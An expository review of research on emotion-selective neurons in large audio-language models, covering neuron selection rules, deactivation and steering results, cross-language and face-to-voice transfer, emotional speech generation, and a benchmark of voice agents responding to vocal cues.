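The entropy rule favours A in the table, but in practice A may be discarded before its entropy is compared. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that first discards neurons that fire too rarely for every emotion, then collects low-entropy neurons from the rest, and finally chooses among these by firing probability. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025),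 the earlier study that introduced the contrast rule, set the cutoff for discarding neurons at the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities. If the emotion study used the same cutoff and it came to 0.6, A would be discarded in the first step. Two of the three steps depend on how often neurons fire, so poor results from this rule don't show that entropy is a bad measure of selectivity.

The mean-deviation and contrast rules agree on neurons A and B but differ on others. A neuron that fires at 0.42 for anger, 0.41 for happiness and 0.10 for the other two emotions has a deviation of 0.16 for anger, higher than A's, but its contrast score is only 0.01 because it hardly distinguishes anger from happiness. The mean-deviation rule can also select a neuron for an emotion because it fires unusually little for that emotion. Neuron A scores 0.10 for neutral, the emotion for which it fires least,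 so amplifying it to strengthen "neutral" could easily weaken it instead.

### Switching the neurons off

Deactivation sets the selected gate values to zero at every position. The self-effect is the resulting change in accuracy on the emotion the neurons were selected for, and the cross-effect is the average change on the other four. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the three collections. Random selection ignores emotion, so the table gives only one value for it.

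| Rule | Qwen2.5-Omni: self / cross | Kimi-Audio: self / cross | Audio Flamingo 3: self / cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | 1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Mean deviation | −13.1 / 0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Contrast | −13.5 / 1.8 | −11.7 / 0.4 | −14.6 / 0.7 |

The mean-deviation and contrast rules both gave large self-effects and small cross-effects in all three models. Random sets of neurons, averaged over five draws, changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. This is strong evidence that the selected neurons affect some emotion labels much more than others. The models must also have other ways to reach the right label. Qwen2.5-Omni, whose accuracy averaged 46% before the intervention, still recognised about 33% of the target emotion's clips afterwards, compared with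 the 20% expected from guessing.

The effects vary considerably between collections, which the averages don't show. With the contrast rule, Qwen2.5-Omni's self-effect was −19.6 points on MELD but only −7.4 on MSP-Podcast.

Zhao and colleagues settled on 0.5% after trying several sizes. Even smaller sets hurt recognition of their own emotion most, while larger ones also did more damage to recognition of the others. The researchers also varied the number of correctly labelled clips used to select the neurons. On MSP-Podcast they had at least 800 per emotion, but the effects levelled off with a small fraction of these. In the multilingual follow-up, the effects levelled off at about 50 clips per emotion. Neuron studies are therefore feasible for emotions with few recordings, provided the model labels enough of them correctly.

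### Why frequency selection broke Audio Flamingo 3

The frequency rule cut Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion. On MELD, accuracy fell from 49.4% to about 13%. Guessing without using the recording would score about 20% on a balanced test, so the model must have given no valid answer about a third of the time, unless its valid answers were systematically wrong.

Damage to the model's ability to produce text would explain this. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, switched off the most strongly active gate values in LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Switching off five was enough to stop it from producing any text. A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after they switched off between 1,200 and 10,600. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*,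 found similarly critical neurons in 21 text models, including some from the Qwen2.5 family, although most of these neurons were in a different part of the feed-forward block. A set of 2,650 neurons chosen for firing constantly could well include a few that Audio Flamingo 3 needs to produce any answer.

It also makes sense that the self-effect and cross-effect are almost equal, because neurons like B rank near the top for every emotion and the frequency rule therefore selects nearly the same set each time. If a researcher had measured only anger, a 35-point drop would have looked like evidence of neurons specific to anger.

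The same rule changed Kimi-Audio's accuracy by less than a point, but many answers can change even when accuracy barely does. In the culture study, Zhao and colleagues found that removing frequently firing neurons from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, changed 17% of its answers but raised its accuracy by a point. The emotion study reports only accuracy, so it is unclear how much the frequency rule affected Kimi-Audio's answers.

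### Amplifying the neurons

Steering multiplies the selected gate values by 1 + *α*, so an *α* of 0.5 turns a value of 2 into 3. The table shows the results for the contrast rule, again averaged over the three collections. The last column combines the two effects, counting the cross-effect four times, once for each of the other emotions.

| Model | Self-effect | Cross-effect | All five emotions |
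|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.9 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.4 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

The paper gives Kimi-Audio's cross-effect as −0.4, but this average includes an MSP-Podcast result that seems to be missing its minus sign. A value of −0.8 fits the reported differences between self-effects and cross-effects.

The gains are much smaller than the losses from deactivation. This may be partly because zeroing a gate value removes it entirely, while a moderate *α* changes it less. Raising *α* increased the gain on the target emotion but also affected the other emotions more.

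Steering of this kind requires the researcher to choose an emotion in advance, which is no help when the model is supposed to identify it. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried three label-free methods. The "2-Pass" method asks the model for an answer, amplifies the neurons for that emotion, and asks again. "Union" amplifies the neurons for all five emotions together. "Mix" also amplifies all five sets, but gives more weight to those that are already active:

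*w*(*e*) = exp(*q*(*e*) / *τ*) / Σ exp(*q*(*e′*) / *τ*)

Here *q*(*e*) is the average gate value of the neurons for emotion *e* in a layer, and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour the most active set. The method multiplies each set by 1 + *αw*(*e*).

None of the three label-free methods worked reliably. At the highest strength, Union raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by 2.1 points on IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast but lowered it by 1.1 on MELD. It lowered Kimi-Audio's accuracy by about 4 points on IEMOCAP and on MELD. Mix raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by about 0.9 points on average. These changes are close to the noise, since one of the random controls raised Kimi-Audio's IEMOCAP score by 1.6 points, more than any label-free method did.

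Zhao and colleagues suggest that the emotion neurons interfere with each other when several sets are amplified at once. That can't explain the results of 2-Pass, which amplifies only one set. 2-Pass lowered Kimi-Audio's IEMOCAP score from 64.6% to 62.0% at the weakest setting and 60.6% at the strongest. Changing a wrong first answer can't lower accuracy, so the second pass must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. For example, amplifying the "anger" neurons would have made the model stop labelling some angry clips as angry. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that amplification simply pushes the model towards the emotion, and the paper doesn't explain it.

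### Where the neurons are and whether they transfer

On MSP-Podcast, the selected neurons cluster in decoder layers 0, 6 to 8, and 19 to 22, with few in layers 15 to 18. The pattern is similar in all three models, though the neurons for "neutral" are distributed somewhat differently. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that different emotions engage different depths of the network.

The pattern may have little to do with emotion. In Qwen2.5-VL, the neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected for culture also cluster in layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, even though they responded to questions about pictures, with no speech involved. The two studies share the selection method and the Qwen2.5 family of decoders, so firing in these layers may vary a lot whatever the input.

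The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni have closely related decoders. Nvidia built Audio Flamingo 3 around the text model Qwen2.5-7B, according to *MISHAP-Bench* (2026). Zhao and colleagues later found the effects of deactivation in Google's Gemma-4-12B too, so they aren't limited to Qwen decoders. But the layer pattern didn't hold up as well in that study. They found relatively few neurons in the early layers, even in Qwen2.5-Omni with MSP-Podcast. They left the written instruction out of the count, which may be one reason for the difference.

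To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues selected neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni using one speech collection and switched them off while testing the model on another, in all six directions among three collections. Switching off an emotion's neurons still tended to reduce recognition of that emotion most, but some pairs of collections transferred well in one direction and less well in the other. "Neutral" was the least stable emotion. They suggest that the model may label a clip neutral because it detects no evidence of another emotion, in which case there may be no set of "neutral" neurons that transfers between collections.

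The transfer makes it unlikely that the neurons respond only to one collection's speakers or microphones. Other shortcuts remain possible, because all three collections are in English and all the tests use the same multiple-choice question. A neuron that responds to the word "hate", or one that helps the model choose the answer "anger", could transfer just as well as one that responds to an angry voice.

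### Hearing anger or answering "anger"

Zhao and colleagues record only correct answers, so every clip in the "anger" group has an angry label and the model answered "anger" for it. A neuron that responds to the voice can therefore look the same as one that helps choose the answer. The table shows invented firing probabilities for one neuron of each kind.

| Clip and answer | Neuron for the voice | Neuron for the answer |
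|---|---|---|
| Angry clip, answer "anger" | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Angry clip, answer "neutral" | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Neutral clip, answer "anger" | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Neutral clip, answer "neutral" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two neurons are identical in the first and last rows, the only rows that contain correct answers. Deactivation doesn't distinguish them either, since removing either one would lower accuracy on angry clips. Some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which makes the neurons even harder to tell apart.

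The shuffled numbering rules out neurons that merely favour option 3. But the model still has to choose an emotion before it can find the matching number, and a neuron could be involved in that step. In the later study, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in late layers may partly reflect the choice of an answer, but argue that the shuffled numbering and the transfer they found between speech and faces make a purely verbal explanation unlikely. Their argument is reasonable, but both tasks involve choosing the category "anger", so the transfer could also come from neurons involved in that choice.

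Clips that the model mislabels would help show whether the neurons respond to the emotion in the audio or to the model's choice of label. Qwen2.5-Omni mislabels more than half of the MELD test clips, so there should be plenty of examples for the two middle rows. The researcher should use clips on which listeners agreed strongly, because an angry clip that the model calls neutral may just sound less angry. The researcher could also record activity while the model transcribes the same clips. The model then has no emotion to choose, so neurons that still fire more for the angry clips can't be responding to the choice.

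### Voice or words

The three collections don't hold the words constant, so the neurons for anger may respond to angry words. This is a serious possibility because words strongly influenced some of these models in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* and EMIS.

Text-only models appear to have emotion neurons too. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for them by masking neurons and measuring the change in prediction accuracy. According to a summary in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), they confirmed such neurons in the Llama family and found that their distribution varied with model size. An audio-language model whose decoder began as a text model may therefore have acquired its "anger" neurons before it was trained on audio.

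The paper does not directly address this. The later finding that neurons selected from photographs of faces also affect speech emotion recognition partly addresses it, because a photograph contains no emotional words. But the decoder could still turn an angry face, an angry voice and an angry sentence into the same general concept of anger.

The most direct test would be to select neurons using MSP-Podcast and switch them off while testing the model on CREMA-D, where the sentences are the same for every emotion. If recognition of anger still falls, the neurons affect how the model labels voices. Audio Flamingo 3 would suit this test because its accuracy on CREMA-D is high enough for a drop to be clear.

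A researcher could use EMIS to test whether the neurons respond to words or tone of voice, by comparing their activations for angry words in a neutral voice and neutral words in an angry voice. For Audio Flamingo 3, another useful check would be to feed transcripts to the original Qwen2.5-7B and see whether the same neurons rank highest. If they do, their sensitivity to emotion probably comes from that text-only model.

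### Recognition or answer bias

As with direction injection, the gains from steering may only mean that the model gives the target answer more often. The results fit this explanation, because the gain on the target emotion and the losses on the others almost cancel out, and overall accuracy changes by no more than 0.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues largely accept this. They describe steering as a way to bias predictions towards the target emotion and present it as evidence of control.

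The same doubt applies to deactivation, where it matters more. The MELD test set has 200 clips for each of five emotions. When Zhao and colleagues switched off Qwen2.5-Omni's contrast-selected neurons for one emotion, the model lost about 39 correct answers on that emotion but gained about 27 on the other four, a net loss of only 12 out of 1,000 clips. Making the model less likely to answer "anger" could produce this result, because it would then miss more angry clips but mislabel fewer of the others as angry. Across all three collections, deactivation with the contrast rule lowered overall accuracy by 1.3 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 2.0 in Kimi-Audio and 2.4 in Audio Flamingo 3.

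Publishing how often the model gave each answer to each kind of clip would help by showing false alarms as well as hits. A stronger test would apply Peng and Nuchged's correction for answer bias after deactivating the neurons. If the correction restores most of the lost accuracy, the neurons mainly affect how likely the model is to give a particular answer. If accuracy stays low, the model has lost information it needs to distinguish the emotion.

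The researcher could also test steering while playing the model silence. Silence contains no emotion to recognise, so if amplifying the "anger" neurons makes the model answer "anger" more often, that increase must be bias.

### Controls that are closer than random neurons

The random sets were drawn from all the decoder layers, while the selected neurons cluster in a few. If those layers are more sensitive to damage, the random control understates how much harm any set of neurons in them would do. Zhao and colleagues report that in pilot checks, random neurons matched by layer had similar effects to unmatched ones. They used unmatched sets to save computation but give no figures for the matched ones.

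The cross-effects answer this doubt better. Neurons selected for sadness come from much the same layers as neurons selected for anger, yet switching them off does little harm to anger recognition. Layer sensitivity alone can't explain this. It could still affect the size of the self-effects, so it would be worth comparing them with the effects of zeroing random neurons matched for both layer and firing probability. Many neurons in an unmatched random set may rarely fire, and zeroing those would change very little.

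The cross-effects are averages over four emotions, so they can hide large effects on individual emotions. If switching off the "anger" neurons lowered accuracy on happiness by 8 points and raised it on sadness by 8, the two changes would cancel out. The paper's detailed results show that effects on other emotions are mostly small, though some are not negligible.

Anger and happiness are a natural pair to check because both often involve loud, energetic speech. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a related problem in a model that listens and speaks at the same time. The study used ESD to compute a steering direction for each of four emotions. The directions for different high-arousal emotions were almost as similar as the directions for one emotion computed from different speakers, and steering had the effect its label implied only for the emotion with a clearly separate direction.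 The study covers one model and tests speech generation rather than recognition, so it only suggests that recognition could have a similar problem.

The contrast rule helps avoid selecting neurons that respond to arousal rather than emotion, since a neuron that responds equally to anger and happiness scores near zero. MSP-Podcast would allow a stricter test because its raters scored arousal separately from emotion. A researcher could select "anger" neurons using only angry and happy clips with the same arousal rating, then test whether deactivating them still lowers accuracy on anger but not on happiness.

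## Testing the neurons across languages, faces and generated speech

A neuron that affects recognition in only one collection may respond to that collection's topics or recording conditions rather than to emotion. But the neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected tended to keep their effect in other English collections. In 2026 the group repeated the experiment with other languages, photographs of faces, and speech that the models generate.

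### Neurons selected in eight languages

*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* covers Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The researchers selected neurons separately in Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu, using the contrast rule and the top 0.5% as before. They used French, German, Persian and Russian only for testing. The emotions were anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

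The study found mostly different neurons for different languages. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index was below 0.10 for most pairs of languages. In Qwen2.5-Omni, an index of 0.10 would mean that two sets of about 2,650 neurons share about 480. Two random sets would share about 13, so the overlap is small but far above chance.

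Low overlap doesn't prove that each language has its own neurons, because the selection itself is unstable. Many neurons have nearly the same score, so a small change in the clips moves some of them across the cutoff. In the group's study of generated speech, the researchers selected neurons twice for each emotion from the same model and collection, changing only whether people or software judged which clips were successful. The average overlap between the two selections was 0.12, hardly more than between languages. Splitting one language's clips in half and comparing the two selections would give a proper baseline, but the multilingual study doesn't report this.

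A better measure of what the languages share comes from splitting each neuron's firing probability into parts. For language *l* and emotion *e*,

*P*(*l*, *e*) = *m* + *u*(*l*) + *b*(*e*) + *γ*(*l*, *e*) + noise

Here *m* is the neuron's average, and *u*(*l*) is how much more it fires in language *l*, whatever the emotion. *b*(*e*) is the effect of emotion *e* shared across languages, and *γ*(*l*, *e*) is the extra effect specific to language *l*. If a neuron fires 10 points more often for anger than for neutral in both English and Polish, *b* accounts for the whole difference. If the gap is 20 points in English and zero in Polish, *b* accounts for the average gap of 10 and *γ* accounts for each language's departure from it.

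The language-independent share is the variance of *b* divided by the combined variance of *b* and *γ*. After correction for sampling noise, it was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo 3, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. These shares are for the neurons that ranked highest with all eight languages pooled. Pooling favours neurons with a shared effect, so the share is probably lower among neurons selected in one language.

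### Combining the languages

To find neurons that work across languages, the study puts each neuron's contrast scores on a common scale and combines them:

score = mean over languages − *λ* × standard deviation over languages

The constant *λ* sets the penalty for variation. Suppose neuron A scores 3 in each of four languages, while neuron B scores 7, 5, 3 and 1. B has the higher mean (4) but a standard deviation of 2.24.

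| Rule | Neuron A | Neuron B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty (*λ* = 0) | 3 | 4 | B |
| *λ* = 0.3 | 3 | 3.33 | B |
| *λ* = 1 | 3 | 1.76 | A |
| Score in the weakest language | 3 | 1 | A |

The study settled on *λ* = 0.3, at which the method would still choose the uneven neuron. Effects were largest with small penalties, fell sharply once *λ* passed about 1, and were close to those of random neurons at about 3. The researchers had predicted this. They measure the average effect over new languages, so a high mean score helps more than even scores do. A large penalty also removes neurons whose scores vary only because the model labelled few clips correctly in some languages. The method's full name is "Consistency-Regularized Fusion", but its benefit seems to come from using several collections and very little from enforcing consistency.

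The table gives results for the four languages not used in the selection. The effect is the self-effect of deactivation minus the cross-effect. The "best single language" is whichever of the eight gave the largest effect.

| Model | Average recall before (%) | English neurons | Best single language | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 62.3 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −9.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 64.6 | −12.8 | −15.0 | −19.3 |
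| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 32.9 | −7.9 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29.5 | −6.8 | −6.8 | −7.9 |

Neurons selected using English alone had a clear effect in other languages. Combining the languages helped a lot in Audio Flamingo 3 and Kimi-Audio, slightly in Qwen2.5-Omni, and not at all in MiniCPM-o-4.5 compared with its best single language, Mandarin. Amplifying the combined neurons had smaller effects, between 3.6 and 6.5 points, and in Qwen2.5-Omni the Mandarin neurons did slightly better. The researchers chose *λ* after averaging over all twelve languages, which may slightly favor the combined neurons.

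Two of the new collections, CaFE in French and EmoDB in German, also help separate the effects of words and voice, because their actors say the same few sentences in every emotion, as in CREMA-D. The English neurons came from podcasts, where words and emotion vary together. Switching them off still had an effect of −8.5 points in French and −9.9 in German for Kimi-Audio, and −6.5 and −2.4 for Audio Flamingo 3. At least some of these neurons therefore affect how the models label voices, though part of the effect could be answer bias, as in the earlier deactivation experiments.

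### Language, collection and low accuracy

Each language comes from a single collection, so the speakers, microphones and recording method change along with the language. The English clips come from podcasts, for example, while the Italian ones are recordings of volunteers simulating emotions. If a neuron fires for anger in one and not the other, the cause could be the language or the acting. The researchers acknowledge this, and they found that whether speech was acted or natural predicted similarities between collections at least as well as how closely the languages are related.

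This matters more for interpreting the differences between languages than the transfer between them. Neurons that keep their effect when both the language and the collection change have passed a harder test than if only one had changed. But differences between the collections may largely explain the part of the firing that the study calls language-specific.

ESD could help to separate the effects of language and recording method, because its English and Mandarin speech comes from one recording project. If neurons selected from ESD's English half resemble those from its Mandarin half more than those from MSP-Podcast, which is also in English, the recording method matters more than the language.

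Low accuracy is a further problem. Average recall over the twelve languages was only 29% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 30% for MiniCPM-o-4.5, compared with 20% for guessing. By the earlier calculation, about 60% of Qwen2.5-Omni's correct answers would be lucky guesses. MiniCPM-o-4.5 labelled almost 99% of neutral clips correctly because it answered "neutral" for nearly every clip. It recognised 0.7% of the angry Polish clips in the test, so its Polish "anger" neurons were probably identified from about four recordings.

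Accuracy also limits what deactivation can show about each emotion. Anger, happiness and sadness had the largest effects, but the language-independent shares don't suggest that models represent these emotions most similarly across languages. The shares average 0.52 for neutral and 0.50 for fear, against 0.41 to 0.43 for the other three. Fear had weak effects at least partly because the models rarely recognised it. MiniCPM-o-4.5 got under 1% of fearful clips right, so deactivation could hardly lower its accuracy on them.

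### From voices to faces and back

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, which compares neurons selected using speech clips from MSP-Podcast with neurons selected using photographs of faces from AffectNet. The researchers used correctly labelled clips and photographs to select the neurons in Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, then switched off each set in both tasks. The table gives the self-effect and cross-effect in percentage points.

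| Model | Task | Accuracy before (%) | Speech neurons off | Face neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Speech | 35.9 | −14.9 / 1.4 | −8.5 / 0.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Speech | 27.5 | −5.3 / 1.7 | −4.1 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech | 36.9 | −11.7 / 1.7 | −7.3 / 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Faces | 60.5 | −18.1 / 0.9 | −25.8 / 2.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Faces | 64.0 | −5.3 / −0.3 | −10.3 / 0.8 |
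| Qwen2.5-Omni | Faces | 48.6 | −7.2 / −0.7 | −10.4 / 0.3 |

Speech and face neurons had 52% to 78% as much effect on the other task as that task's own neurons. Random sets of neurons changed accuracy by at most about one point. The effect of amplification also transferred between the tasks, though more weakly. Amplifying speech neurons raised recognition of the matching facial emotion by 1.8 to 6.9 points, and amplifying face neurons raised recognition of the matching vocal emotion by 2.4 to 4.0 points.

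The transfer is surprisingly strong given that the speech and face sets for the same emotion share few neurons, though they overlap more than sets for different emotions. Perhaps the shared neurons account for most of the transfer, or perhaps different neurons feed into the same later step. Switching off only the shared neurons, and then only the rest, would help distinguish between these explanations.

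The speech scores are low here as well. MiniCPM-o-4.5's 27.5% exactly matches its English score in the multilingual study, so the test clips are probably the same. In that study, the model recognised 98.7% of the neutral clips but only two of the 150 fearful ones (1.3%). At that rate, it would correctly identify about 24 of the remaining fearful clips in MSP-Podcast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the researchers used 100 correct clips per emotion. MiniCPM-o-4.5's speech results therefore add little evidence. In the other two models, lucky guesses would mostly add noise to the neuron selection, which should weaken transfer rather than create it.

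Gemma has the largest effects in both directions, but it may rely least on the sound of the voice. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, it did no better with original recordings than with synthetic readings of the same words. Its "speech" neurons may respond mainly to the podcast speakers' words, in which case the clearest transfer in the study is between faces and words.

### Changing the emotion of generated speech

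Some audio-language models also generate speech. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (March 2026), Zhao and colleagues tested whether neurons can control the emotion in that speech. They gave three models neutral English recordings from ESD and asked for the same words in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice. They recorded decoder neurons only when the output had the requested emotion and nearly the same wording, then applied the contrast rule.

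This selects a new set of neurons, and the study didn't test whether the neurons that affect recognition also change generated speech. The written instruction also names the target emotion, so an "anger" neuron here may partly respond to the word "angry". Amplifying it could work much like giving the instruction more weight.

Without intervention, the models usually failed to produce speech with the requested emotion. emotion2vec, a classifier that judges emotion from sound, detected the requested emotion in 25% of Qwen2.5-Omni's outputs and 2% of MiniCPM-o-4.5's. Qwen2.5-Omni produced an angry voice in only 0.13% of cases. At that rate, the 1,200 recordings in the selection data would give about two successes, so the researchers would have fallen far short of their target of 50 per emotion unless they used a more lenient judge.

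The next table shows the trade-off for Qwen2.5-Omni as the amplification *α* increases. The second judge is Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the original sentence. It was 19.0% before the intervention.

| *α* | Requested emotion, emotion2vec (points) | Requested emotion, Qwen3-Omni (points) | Word error rate (%) |
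|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.8 | +0.4 | 19.3 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 20.7 |
| 1 | +4.3 | +3.6 | 29.7 |
| 2 | +8.9 | +20.7 | 203.7 |

At the highest strength there were twice as many errors as words, so the model's text must have averaged at least twice the length of the original. A few very long replies could account for much of that. Changed wording may also explain why the emotional gain was far larger when measured by Qwen3-Omni than by emotion2vec. Qwen3-Omni's answers matched the words in 81% of the VoxParadox questions, so it may have been responding to text that had become more emotional.

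With *α* at 1, twenty people compared outputs with and without the intervention. They judged the altered version closer to the requested emotion in 62% of pairs and the original in 27%. They could hear the words as well as the voice, so their judgments don't isolate the effect of the voice either. Neurons selected from conversions that people had approved gave most of the gain (3.2 points) with about half the extra word errors, which suggests that cleaner examples can reduce these errors.

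The results differed for the other models. In Kimi-Audio, the gain was 1.2 points as measured by emotion2vec and 7.7 as measured by Qwen3-Omni, while word errors rose by 1.9 points. MiniCPM-o-4.5 barely changed. In Qwen2.5-Omni, anger neurons worked about equally well on new speakers, but happiness neurons had almost no effect on them.

Repeating the procedure in Qwen2.5-Omni's separate speech component, which turns the decoder's output into sound, had no useful effect. The effective neurons were in the decoder, mostly in its middle and later layers. The speech component may have its own controls for emotion, but this method didn't find them.

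*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* reports a similar side effect in Moshi, the listening and speaking model. Its experiment fixed the text and measured errors in the audio, whereas Zhao and colleagues checked the model's written text, a method that would miss unclear pronunciation. Steering Moshi towards anger raised the word error rate from 24% to 32%, and steering towards surprise raised it to 72%. Random directions of the same size left it between 21% and 29%.

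### Emotion in text-only models

Models that process only text still represent emotion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them on short descriptions of events from people who had reported their own emotions. Using linear probes, they found that information about the emotion built up until the middle layers and changed little afterwards. In the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, it levelled off at about layer 10.

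Tak and colleagues then copied activity from a description of one emotion into the model as it processed a description of another. Copying the output of the attention units, which move information between words, transferred the emotion mainly when done in layers 9 to 11. The final position also began to draw on emotionally important words at layer 9. The models seem to collect emotional evidence from the text in a few middle layers and then pass on the result. Like the neuron studies, this one used only correctly labelled examples.

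Tak and colleagues also found some internal structure in how models represent emotions. Psychologists use the term "appraisal" for a person's evaluation of a situation, such as whether it is pleasant or who caused it. They could shift a model's answer from sadness to guilt by strengthening its representation of one appraisal, the person's own responsibility. A neuron study with five emotion labels can't detect such distinctions.

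In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues used written stories to find a direction in the model's activity for each emotion. Xing, Liu and colleagues write in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) that these directions are arranged similarly to human judgements of emotion and can change both the model's judgements and its behaviour.

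Xing and colleagues applied the same approach to models that read text and images. They derived one set of directions from stories and another from pictures, including photographs of faces. Matching directions had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding a story direction while the model processed a face changed its interpretation of the face about as much as adding a picture direction did. A small overlap between speech and face neurons is therefore weak evidence that they have different functions.

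### Vocal detectors or general concepts

The results best fit a general representation of each emotion that a voice, a face or a sentence can activate. Neurons that help choose between the answer categories would also fit, and the selected sets may well contain both kinds. The neurons can't all be detectors of vocal features such as pitch and loudness, because neurons selected using photographs of faces still affect emotion recognition in speech. They can't all be detectors of emotional words either, given the French and German results.

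Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, give further evidence that Qwen2.5-Omni represents emotion in similar ways across text, sound and images. A probe trained on the model's activity for audio identified the emotion of written text 56% of the time, against 20% for guessing. After Wang and colleagues removed the directions for valence and arousal, accuracy fell to 18%. They conclude that these two dimensions organise what text, sound and images share. But they tested only anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, and valence and arousal already separate all of these except anger and fear, so the test had little chance of finding shared categories beyond the two dimensions.

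It is less certain whether the general representation comes from text. The decoders may already have had it when they were text models, so training on audio only had to connect an angry voice to an existing concept of anger. But that training could also have changed the concept or added new neurons. Xing and colleagues found directions using written text and tested them on faces, but none of these studies does the same with neurons and voices.

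A researcher could select "anger" neurons from written stories, switch them off in the audio-language model, and test the model on CREMA-D. If recognition of angry voices falls about as much as it does when neurons selected from speech are switched off, the model is using the same representation of anger for speech and text. If recognition hardly falls, the model has probably learned a separate representation for speech from its audio training.

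Cloned speech can be used to test the speech neurons. *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) used a synthesiser to copy emotional IEMOCAP recordings in the same voice but without the emotion. The parts of the recording that the model had relied on most when labelling the emotion became less prominent in the copies, which suggests that it was using vocal cues absent from the transcript. Playing both versions to the model while recording its "anger" neurons would show how much of their activity depends on the voice. If they fire just as often for the flat copy, they are responding to the words.

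## What recognition accuracy does not show about affective competence

Zhao and colleagues studied emotion neurons partly because people increasingly talk to voice assistants, whose affective competence matters for users' trust and safety. Affective competence is the ability to interpret emotional expression in context and respond to it suitably. Their experiments measure only whether a model picks the right label from a list of five. A good score on that task does not show that the model would respond well to someone who is upset, that it would notice other states such as pain, or that it has emotions itself.

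### From naming an emotion to responding suitably

Suppose someone tells a debt collector's voice agent, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." The agent should take the payment if the caller is calm, but if the caller is sobbing, hardship programmes usually review the account first. An agent could label the sobbing correctly and still take the payment without that review.

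The call comes from VoxParity, a benchmark published in September 2026. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) tested 28 systems on 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency calls. Within each scenario, the words stay the same while the voice or background sound changes, and in nearly every scenario this changes the correct action. The system chooses a software command, such as one that processes a payment, so a program can check the choice without a human judge.

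An agent can get many of these calls right from the words alone. Mangla therefore compares each system with a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model chooses the action:

gain = (system with audio − system with transcript) − (pipeline with audio − pipeline with transcript)

A system that scores 0.50 with the audio and 0.38 with the transcript does better by 0.12 with the audio. Subtracting the 0.01 difference between the pipeline's own scores leaves a gain of 0.11. Of the 23 systems that could also take a transcript, 11 had a gain reliably above zero. On calls with a vocal or background cue, the median score of all 28 systems was 0.34, the same as the pipeline's.

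The systems' errors were mostly failures to take a protective step. When the sound warranted one, they carried out the routine request 41% of the time, while they took a protective step on only 12% of ordinary calls.

Some of these errors happened after the system had recognised the cue. The table shows five calls where all four leading systems named the cue correctly when asked about it separately.

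| Caller's words | Voice | Action under the rule | Routine action | Leading systems that took the routine action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm alright, dear" | Slurred | Welfare check | Routine check-in | 4 of 4 |
| "Oh absolutely, add that on" | Sarcastic | Record a refusal | Start a warranty sign-up | 4 of 4 |
| "That's everything I have" | Sobbing | Hardship review | Take the payment | 3 of 4 |
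| "There's water everywhere" | Panicked | Emergency response | Open a claim | 0 of 4 |
| "My chest's been a bit tight" | Gasping | Ambulance | Book an appointment | 0 of 4 |

Across all such calls, the four systems took the routine action 6% of the time when they had recognised panic, gasping, grief or similar alarm, and 52% of the time when they had recognised quieter states, such as confusion and resignation. The rate was still 50% for quiet states that the speech synthesiser had expressed strongly, so faint acting doesn't explain the difference.

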